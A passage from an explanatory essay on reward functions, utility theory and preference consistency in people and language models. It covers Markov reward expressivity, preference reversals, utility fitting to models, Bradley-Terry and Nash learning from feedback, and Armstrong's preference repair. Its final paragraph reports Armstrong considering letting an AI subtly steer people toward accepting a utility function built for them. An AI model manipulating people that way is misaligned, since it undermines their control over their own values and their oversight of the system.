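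*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gets a similar result from a single extra condition, called temporal $\gamma$-indifference. For each possible first step $t$, there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that putting $t$ in front of any two histories multiplies the gap between them by $\gamma(t)$. The paper proves that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy this condition and the usual four if and only if they have a utility function of the form

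$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Suppose a coin toss will give someone either a wonderful holiday or a dull meeting, and an hour's wait must come before one of the two. When $\gamma(t)$ is 1, the condition requires them not to care which outcome the wait comes before, even though they would be more impatient for the holiday.

The user who wants exactly one question violates this condition because they prefer N after A and A after N. A multiplier between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove a preference, but it can't reverse it. Adding "already asked" to the state solves the problem because the futures after A and after N no longer count as the same.

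Most systems use the same discount at every step, which is more restrictive still. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) accordingly replaces the condition with a version for fixed discounts. Pitis argues that rationality doesn't require a fixed discount. Besides the four usual conditions, Pitis assumes that:

- differences in what a policy would do in situations that never arise don't matter
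- preferences among plans stay the same before and after an action
- what happens in the very distant future eventually makes no difference

These seven conditions lead to a discount that can vary with the state and action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

In Pitis's example, a walker follows a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle 0 and the high 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis also assigns values to four routes that include jumps. If we use a discount of 0.9 and choose rewards to fit those four routes and the high path, staying on the low path gets a value of −30 and staying on the middle path gets −20. This reverses their order, and no other fixed discount corrects it. There is always a reward function with a fixed discount that ranks the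 truly best policy first, but it can rank the others in the wrong order. Rewarding only "ask, then don't" has the same problem.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that memoryless preferences have step-by-step rewards even without continuity, but each reward is then a list of numbers. The agent compares the totals for the first number and uses the totals for later numbers only to break ties. This suits the stricter user, who wanted above all to minimise the risk of an unapproved air fare.

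### Tasks that no reward function fits

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways a developer might describe a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of histories of a fixed length, which may also have gaps

For each kind, they prove that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward function that works. The theorem covers finite environments and policies that choose one definite action in each state.

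Their main counterexample resembles the two payments. There are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it uses each action in exactly one state. No reward function fits this task. To see why, suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be what the two actions contribute to the expected return in the first state, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ what they contribute in the second. The acceptable policies are worth $x_1 + y_2$ and $x_2 + y_1$, and the unacceptable ones are worth $x_1 + y_1$ and $x_2 + y_2$. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than both unacceptable ones. Another task that no reward function fits is "always move in the same direction" for an agent on a grid, if the state is only the agent's position.

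Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the sets were random, the experiment doesn't show how often developers will run into the problem. The paper's algorithms are more useful in practice, because given a finite environment and an explicit task, they find a suitable reward function or report that none exists, in polynomial time.

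Skalse and Abate look at three kinds of task that people might want done. The first involves risk. Suppose a user's utility is the square root of their total savings. With nothing saved so far, they would rather save £5 for certain, which has a utility of about 2.24, than have an even chance of saving £11 or nothing, which has an expected utility of about 1.66. But if the assistant has already saved them £100, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.27 to 10.25. The right choice depends on the running total, which an ordinary state may not contain.

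Skalse and Abate prove that when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward function can have a return that is the square root, or any other curved increasing function, of another reward function's return. Their theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, but most of these may be impossible in a particular environment. If the agent can never reach the same state by two routes, the state already determines the history and the restriction no longer applies. In other environments, the developer can add the running total of the original reward to the state and reward each increase in the total's square root, without discounting.

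The second kind of task has several objectives. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward function can represent a rule for combining them only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Suppose the assistant books for Ana and Ben, and the developer wants whichever of them expects the worse result to do as well as possible. Each choice is then scored by the lower of their two expected results. One option gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, and another does the reverse, so each scores 0. A coin toss between them gives both travellers an expected 0.5, so it scores 0.5. An expected utility function would give the coin toss the average of the two options' scores, which is 0. Like the mother's preference for tossing a coin, the rule violates independence, so a reward function can't represent it even with more memory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* identifies the same problem in goals that maximise one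 expected total while keeping another above a limit.

The third kind concerns what the agent could do. For example, "Always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back, whether or not it uses it. In one known environment, a developer can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying in them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function works in every environment, unless the ability makes no real difference to the task. A user who wants to be able to cancel a trip faces this problem when the travel assistant moves to a website with different rules. If the website shows whether a ticket is refundable, though, the state can include that.

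Developers have alternatives to Markov rewards. A reward machine keeps a small memory of what has happened and gives rewards accordingly, like the "already asked" flag. Linear temporal logic describes which sequences of events are acceptable. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that each can produce a ranking of policies that Markov rewards can't. Without any randomness, though, temporal logic only sorts policies into two groups, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst. Another option is to give each whole history a number without assuming that it splits into rewards, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) does.

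### Different rewards for the same preferences

When a suitable reward function exists, there are usually many. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing, as with any utility function. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious change, called potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and adds

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

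to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. For two steps, the additions come to

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The $\Phi$ terms for the middle state cancel, as do those for every intermediate state in a longer history. If $\Phi$ is 0 where the task ends, the total reward of every history that starts in $s_0$ changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking stays the same.

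Suppose a developer wants to encourage the assistant to look at the airline's fares. A bonus of 2 for opening the fares page could lead it to open the page again and again. If the developer instead sets $\Phi$ to 2 on that page and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, the assistant gains 2 when it arrives and loses 2 when it leaves. The early reward still guides it to the page, but it gains nothing by leaving and returning.

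The earlier functions $u_1$ and $u_2$ ranked the travel user's four histories in the same way but disagreed about gambles. Markov rewards leave less room for such disagreement. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, the ranking of all conceivable infinite sequences determines the return except for its zero and unit. Long histories can replace lotteries because comparing one large reward with several small ones reveals their relative sizes. This helps only if the user's preferences fit a Markov reward function.

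A developer who learns rewards from a user's behaviour or comparisons needs to know which differences between reward functions the data can't reveal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work this out for several kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, where the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. By their test, the data are enough for a given purpose if every reward function that fits them gives the same result, because the developer can then use any of them.

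For example, suppose the assistant can join a waiting list that produces a cheap seat half the time. One reward function gives 6 for getting the seat and 2 for missing it, and another gives 4 either way. Both make the waiting list worth 4 on average, so they rank every policy identically, and observing which policy the user chooses can't distinguish them. We could distinguish them by asking the user whether they would rather get the seat or miss it. The difference matters if the chance of a seat later rises to 90%, because the list is then worth 5.6 under the first function and still 4 under the second. If an ordinary ticket is worth 5, an assistant using the first function joins the list, while one using the second buys the ticket.

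## How consistent are the measured preferences of people and of AI systems?

People's choices between gambles mostly fit a ranking, allowing for some noise, but the ranking can depend on how the experimenter asks. Much the same is true of language models. A developer who asks only for comparisons between options may therefore find few contradictions, but many more after also asking for a price for each option.

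### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a safe bet and a long shot, and separately to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Here is a typical pair from this line of research:

- Safe bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1
- Long shot: an 11/36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50

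When a safe bet and a long shot are both worth about $3.85 on average, many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, which used imaginary money, 127 of the 173 students did this every time they chose the safe bet.

Suppose someone prices a long shot at $6 and a safe bet at $4. If those prices match her preferences, she considers the long shot as good as $6 and the safe bet only as good as $4, so by transitivity she should choose the long shot.

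The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear if people had a reason to take the task seriously. In 1979 they compared a group playing for real money with a group that wasn't. People who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without real money and 70% of the time with it. People who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 11% to 13% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

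In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out what causes these reversals by also having people compare each bet with a sum of money between the two prices, say $5. If someone prices the long shot at $6 but would rather have $5, her price was too high. If she prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, her choices form a cycle. About 10% of the reversals were cycles, and about two thirds came solely from overpricing the long shot.

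A user planning a trip might choose the train over the plane but name a higher maximum price for the plane, even after allowing for the fares. A single utility function fitted to both answers will get at least one of them wrong.

### Cycles and changes of mind

Tversky had looked for real cycles in 1969, using five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
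| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

He showed the chances of winning as shaded parts of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Someone might then choose between neighbours by comparing prizes, preferring a to b, b to c and so on. But when comparing a with e, they might notice that e has better odds and prefer it.

Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed likely to make cyclic choices. Each of the eight then chose between the options in every pair 20 times. For most of them, the majority choices formed cycles. This shows that cycles can occur, but not how common they are, because the students were selected for this tendency.

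The choices a person makes most often can also form a cycle even if her preferences are never cyclic at any one time. Suppose she ranks A over B over C a third of the time, B over C over A another third, and C over A over B the remaining third. She then chooses A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. The votes of the three colleagues on train, plane and coach formed a cycle in the same way, but here the three rankings belong to one person at different times.

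Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tested whether changes of mind like this could explain people's choices. At most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true in any ranking. So however someone's rankings vary, the probabilities of making these three choices can't add up to more than 2. In the example above they add up to exactly 2. If she made each choice 90% of the time, they would add up to 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

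In an experiment with 18 people, three sets of gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair, mixtures of transitive rankings fitted almost all of the data.

The test can miss some cycles, though. If someone's preferences cycled in one direction half the time and in the opposite direction the other half, she would choose each option in every pair 50% of the time and pass the test. Michael Birnbaum, another psychologist, has objected that the method uses only these overall proportions and assumes that repeated choices are independent.

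### The Allais choices in experiments

The evidence that people violate independence is also weaker than its reputation. In 2022 Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments on Allais's original version of the choices and concluded that this violation is fragile. It is more likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and some experimental designs produce the opposite pattern.

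Noise can also create the appearance of a violation. Recall that C and D are 11% chances of playing A and B. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C to D, as independence requires, but sometimes chooses the wrong one. C and D are much closer together than A and B, so she will make more mistakes between them. If she picks A 80% of the time and C 55% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, then:

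- she picks A and D, the Allais pattern, 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% of the time
- she picks B and C, the opposite pattern, 0.20 × 0.55 = 11% of the time

An experimenter would see the Allais pattern three times as often as its opposite, even though the participant's preferences satisfy independence. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues made this point in 2024. They tried to avoid the problem by asking people what amounts would make them indifferent in each of the two choices, and found little sign of a systematic preference in the Allais direction.

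Some people still make the Allais choices deliberately. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked whether people regard such choices as errors in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first said which of several rules, including transitivity and independence, they wanted their decisions to follow, with a financial incentive to answer honestly. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they could change the choices, drop the rule or keep both.

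Most participants accepted the rules, and when their choices conflicted with a rule, they changed the choices more often than they dropped the rule. This suggests that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. But pointing out a conflict may pressure people to resolve it, and some participants kept the choices that broke the rule.

### What people will pay to decide for themselves

The travel user cares about being asked before the assistant buys a plane ticket. There is good evidence that people care about procedures like this as well as results.

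*Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2004) brings together much of the evidence that people care about how decisions are made as well as about the outcomes. In a survey of more than 6,000 people in Switzerland, those living in cantons that give citizens more say through referendums reported being happier. The difference was larger for citizens than for foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't vote on them. Self-employed people also report being more satisfied with their work than employees do. These comparisons can't fully rule out other differences between the groups as explanations.

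An experiment can separate the value of deciding from the value of what the decision brings. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, did this in two steps:

1. A participant could choose a project herself or let someone else choose. She stated the least effort the other person would have to put in before she would hand over the decision. At exactly that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally good for her.
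2. Later, she put a price on the two lotteries over money that these options had given her, without any decision attached.

A participant who cared only about money would put the same price on the lottery from keeping the decision and the lottery from handing it over. On average, the lottery from handing it over was worth about 17% more. So participants gave up money to keep control, and most valued control for its own sake. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found in the same year that people would give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on their own performance in a quiz instead of a partner's.

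There is less evidence about what people want from AI assistants. In 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about how much they wanted to be involved in tasks that an AI agent could do. In 47 of the occupations, the most popular answer was an equal partnership between worker and agent. But the workers didn't have to give anything up for this, so we can't infer from their answers what fare increase the travel user would accept in order to be consulted. None of these studies tests whether someone's preferences about being consulted are consistent across many decisions.

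### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions in an afternoon, so they have tested some models far more thoroughly than any person. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times and in both orders, and they chose later pairs to be as informative as possible.

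They report testing 23 models in their main text, but an appendix lists 33. The models range from small versions of Qwen and Llama to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, all from 2024 or earlier.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for how much that utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

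$$P(x ≻ y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{s},$$

where $s$ is the square root of the two variances added together, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The option with the higher average is always the more likely choice, so the fitted preferences can never form a cycle. If they predict choices that weren't used in the fitting, those choices must be close to transitive.

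The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Larger models also had more definite preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. The probability that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, while random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the expected utility theorem requires.

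Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated part of this with 20 newer models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to start on whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. When the tasks were pieces of professional work, the correlation weakened to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant after Wang and colleagues dropped the models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second.

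### Swapping the order of the options

When choosing between two options, many models favour the one in a particular position, and researchers disagree about what this means. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever order the options were in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when "neither" isn't allowed. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50% chance for each option, and this made their utility functions predict better. Wang and colleagues think a cycle of preferences (X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X) is incoherent whether or not position bias causes it.

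Indifference is a plausible explanation when the model values the options about equally, but averaging can also hide a real dependence on order. Suppose a model picks the train 90% of the time when it is listed first and 30% of the time when it is listed second. Averaged over the two orders, it picks the train 60% of the time, so the fitted utility function ranks the train higher. But an assistant that asks the model only once will usually get whichever ticket it listed first.

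Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, kept the two orders separate. They asked GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation, such as disloyalty and physical harm. There were six levels of severity and two orders, which makes 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They applied three tests to each set:

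| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | In every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| One firm ranking | The same, at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | Some mixture of transitive rankings gives all the choice probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Fewer sets passed the mixture test than the first one because a set's majority choices can fit a ranking even when no mixture of rankings fits its choice frequencies. Suppose a model picks A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and A over C only 55% of the time. The majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. But any mixture of rankings that puts A above B 95% of the time and B above C 95% of the time must put A above C at least 90% of the time, so none can match the 55%.

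In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or which violations of transitivity occurred. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven in one order and second from last in the other. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and those rankings were nearly the same. Gemini failed the mixture test on all 12 sets but passed it on its averaged choices.

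The first test applies to whole sets of options, so many sets can fail it even when the cycle rate is below 1%. Seven options contain 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any one of them makes the whole set fail. If each group had an independent 1% chance of a cycle, only about 70% of sets would pass, compared with the 60% that did. This comparison is rough because the groups overlap. The dependence on order is the more serious result. Wasson and colleagues measured the probabilities of the first word with reasoning switched off, so the dependence may be smaller when models reason before they answer.

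Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed similar across seven languages and when prompts contained typing errors, rephrased questions, different labels or long programming logs. But they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and they compared average utilities, which can agree closely even if choices between nearly equal options change.

### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that many models switch between rankings, much as Regenwetter and his colleagues proposed for people. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, compare items within four sets of 50. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

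In one cycle of preferences, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. Chawla and colleagues tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain results like this. If the noise is the same for every item, someone who usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than noise could explain, and they still did when the wording and order stayed the same.

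This is consistent with the Thurstonian model, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only C's utility fluctuates, with a variance of 100. A then beats B every time but beats C only 58% of the time, which breaks the rule without creating a cycle. The cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's majority choices is harder to explain, because a Thurstonian model can produce one only by chance in the sample.

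Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did, especially for the sacrifices and the half-lives. For the jokes and the city populations, the mixture helped little or not at all. They also say that a mixture is hard to tell apart from noise that is correlated between items.

The cycles in the factual tasks suggest that not every mixture of rankings is a conflict between values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The model may just lack a stable estimate of Denver's size. A model that ranks two tickets inconsistently may also not reliably identify which one is refundable.

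### Asking a model for prices

Some systems give a language model a description of a user, ask what that user would pay, and fit a utility function to the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on six models, using flights, flats and hotel rooms, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They asked the models both the most the user would pay for a single item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another.

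Suppose a model says the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the airline charges $300 and $350. The first flight then leaves the user $100 better off and the second $150 better off, so the second could cost $50 more before the two were equally good. If the model says $10 when asked directly, no single set of values fits all of its answers. (This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whichever flight they buy.)

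Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, particularly between answers to the two kinds of question, and repeating the questions didn't remove them. This resembles the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. The test measures only whether the answers agree with each other, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about what the user wants.

### What a low rate of cycles leaves open

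How often cycles appear depends on which outcomes are on the list. According to Ford and colleagues, people's intransitive judgments mostly involve options of nearly equal value. The list of 500 outcomes includes an asteroid striking the Earth and a gift of $10, and only a model with very inconsistent preferences would form a cycle out of outcomes that far apart. The list also contains more than 20 million groups of three, so even a rate of 1% would mean about 200,000 cycles.

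Forced choices can't reveal preferential gaps either. A model that answers "A" half the time may be indifferent or may have a gap, and we could distinguish the two only with a test like adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg. Larger models give more definite answers, which is consistent with completeness, but a model that has to answer will appear to have complete preferences even if it doesn't.

Models can also be transitive and still respond to things that shouldn't matter. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different returns and risks. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, 11 of the models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. But adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one already on offer changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original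 two to the other. On that test, the scores ran from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. (This is a different condition from the independence condition for lotteries, despite the similar name.)

A utility function that fits a model's answers may also predict little of what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The functions correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Other models judged the work done for an outcome the model ranked high against the work done for one it ranked low.

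Judges rated the work for the preferred outcome as better 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the models' answers about outcomes didn't clearly predict the quality of their work. The judges could detect differences in effort, since urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may already have been trying as hard as they would for anyone.

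In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that some preference cycles are unavoidable when a model answers each question in a separate conversation, because it picks the answer most likely to follow the text rather than the action with the highest expected value. Goldstein allows that a model may avoid cycles within a single conversation, and also assumes that an ideal model's word probabilities reflect how likely it considers the statements themselves. A cycle rate near zero on a fixed list doesn't contradict the argument, because Goldstein doesn't specify where the cycles will occur.

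A fixed list of outcomes also leaves out most of what an agent can do, since even a short task can have billions of histories. A few of the example outcomes printed by Mazeika and colleagues describe the model's own work, such as spending an hour on an essay about Hume, but no two of them describe different ways of reaching the same result. Even if a model ranked all 500 outcomes without a cycle, the developer wouldn't know whether it ranks buying a plane ticket after asking above buying the same ticket without asking.

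## What can be done when a user's preferences are inconsistent?

A developer can fit a utility function to inconsistent preferences, repair them first, or do without a single function. Each approach needs different information and loses something different:

| Approach | What it takes in | What it gives out | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a function anyway | Choices between pairs | A number for each option | Cycles |
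| Find a policy that no other beats on average | Choices between pairs | A policy, often a random one | Any ranking of the options |
| Repair the preferences | Preferences and their strengths | One utility function | Whatever the repairs overrule |
| Look for the preferences behind mistakes | Behaviour, plus assumptions about mistakes | One utility function | Neutrality about what counts as a mistake |
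| Leave some comparisons open | Preferences, including conflicting ones | A partial ranking, or several rankings | A decision in every case |
| Follow standards for the agent's role | Standards that people have agreed on | Requirements for the agent | Some of the fit to this user |

### Fitting a function anyway

Developers often train language models by showing people two responses, asking which is better, and fitting a reward to the answers. Most use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option $x$ a reward $r(x)$ and assumes that people choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

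$$P(x ≻ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}.$$

How often people choose $x$ depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give even odds, and people choose $x$ two times in three when its reward is higher by $\log 2$ (about 0.69). The developer picks the rewards that make the observed answers as likely as possible.

Like the Thurstonian model, this formula can't represent a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work uses formulas with this limitation, often because they simplify the derivations. But the fitting procedure still returns an answer when the data contain a cycle.

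Suppose a user chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three, and the developer asks about every pair equally often. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best fit must predict each option's actual average win rate, which makes the fit easy to find.

1. A beats B two times in three and beats C one time in three, so it wins half the time on average. The same is true of B and C.
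2. Equal rewards predict that every option wins half the time, which matches these averages.
3. The best fit is unique except for adding a constant to every reward, so it gives all three options the same reward.

This function is well-defined, but it wrongly predicts even odds for all three pairs. Fitting the answers of a user who was indifferent between A, B and C would give the same rewards. To tell the two users apart, the developer has to compare the predictions with the original answers.

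The fit also depends on which questions the developer asks. If they never ask the user to choose between A and C, rewards of $2\log 2$ for A, $\log 2$ for B and 0 for C fit all the answers perfectly. These rewards imply that the user will choose A over C 80% of the time, but the user actually chooses C two times in three. If the developer leaves out a different pair, a different option gets the highest reward.

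Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the formula can't match the preferences exactly, the fitted rewards depend on how often each option appears in the data. The data can favor one option by accident. If the assistant usually suggests B, few comparisons will be between A and C, so A will get the highest reward.

Even a perfect fit doesn't provide the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because those come from choices between gambles. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three options have rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A lottery with a 2/3 chance of the worst option and a 1/3 chance of the best has an average reward of 0.73, which is higher than the middle option's 0.69. But when people compare an option drawn from the lottery with the middle one, they choose the middle one slightly more than half the time. We can't infer from either result whether anyone would choose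 the lottery itself over the middle option.

### Policies that no other policy beats

Instead of rewards, Munos and colleagues learn the probability that people prefer one response to another, which can represent cycles. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi ≻ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi ≻ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer what policy $\pi$ chooses to what policy $\pi'$ chooses. We can think of this as a game in which two players each try to offer the better response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is why the method is called Nash learning from human feedback. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) explains that an equilibrium policy always exists if policies can choose at random.

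For the cycle of A, B and C, the solution is to choose each option a third of the time. Against a rival that always chooses A, this policy ties when it picks A, wins a third of the time when it picks B, and wins two thirds of the time when it picks C. Counting a tie as half a win, it wins half the time overall, and no rival does better against it.

Small changes in the data affect the Nash policy less than they affect a policy that maximises reward. Suppose the user chooses A over B 70% of the time and is asked about each pair equally often. A now has the highest Bradley–Terry reward, so an agent that maximises reward always chooses A, even though the user still prefers C to A two-thirds of the time. If the user instead chooses A over B 63% of the time, the agent always chooses B. At 70%, the Nash policy chooses C 37.5% of the time and A and B 31.25% each.

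Some cycles don't affect what the agent should do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four responses, where three form a cycle but a majority prefers the fourth to each of them, so the Nash policy always chooses the fourth. The paper also proves that if there are no ties, a reward function can agree with the majority about every pair if and only if there are no cycles.

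They also argue that cycles are nearly inevitable when there are many responses. In their model, each person ranks the responses by drawing a first choice at random, then a second from those that remain, and so on. Each response has a fixed weight that determines how likely people are to draw it. With a fixed number of people (at least three), the probability of a cycle in the majority preferences approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

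However, the probability that someone in this model ranks $x$ above $y$ is the weight of $x$ divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward function can describe the whole population exactly. The cycles appear because the votes come from a limited number of people. Each person in the model has a strict ranking, so the theorem doesn't show that individual users have cyclic preferences.

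Later work has made Nash learning more practical. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty makes the solution unique. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives another algorithm for finding that solution. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

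Nash learning doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If a user slightly prefers the plane on 60% of days and dreads it on the other 40%, the Nash policy always books the plane. Bradley–Terry rewards have the same problem. An assistant that uses a random policy should draw once and keep the result, because if it draws again every time it reviews the booking, it may repeatedly pay to change the ticket.

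### Repairing the preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed building a utility function from people's inconsistent preferences. He starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their own mental models by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. Wishing to be rich rather than poor is an example. Roughly, the method is to:

1. collect partial preferences and their strengths, using short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind
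2. group similar preferences and extend them to situations the person hasn't considered
3. put the groups on a common scale and add them, giving stronger preferences more weight
4. adjust the weights using meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous

Armstrong wants a utility function because he thinks an AI system that can modify itself is more likely to keep one, and because utility functions are easier to apply in new situations. He doesn't claim that each person has a true utility function.

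One objection is that the result depends on the weights and on the order of the repairs. Suppose the travel user cares about speed and cheapness, and the developer scores the tickets like this:

| Ticket | Speed | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1 | 0 |
| Train | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Coach | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the train scores highest, at 1.1 compared with 1 for each of the others. The plane scores highest if we double the weight of speed, and the coach does if we double the weight of cheapness instead.

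Now suppose the user wants to be less stingy, so the developer halves the weight of cheapness. If the developer has already made the weights equal, the plane wins. If the developer halves the weight first and then makes the weights equal, the second step undoes the halving and the train wins.

Armstrong accepts that the method leaves many such choices open, and hopes that they won't matter much. He argues that people's strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, will prevent disastrous results. This is a reason to expect the function to avoid catastrophes, but it could still pick the wrong ticket.

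Extending preferences to new situations is also hard. As one critic pointed out, someone may value positive conscious experiences without knowing which physical systems have them. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet solve this problem.

People may also reject a function that an AI presents as what they really want. Armstrong suggests involving them in building it, but he considers letting the AI subtly steer them towards accepting it too. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change the function.

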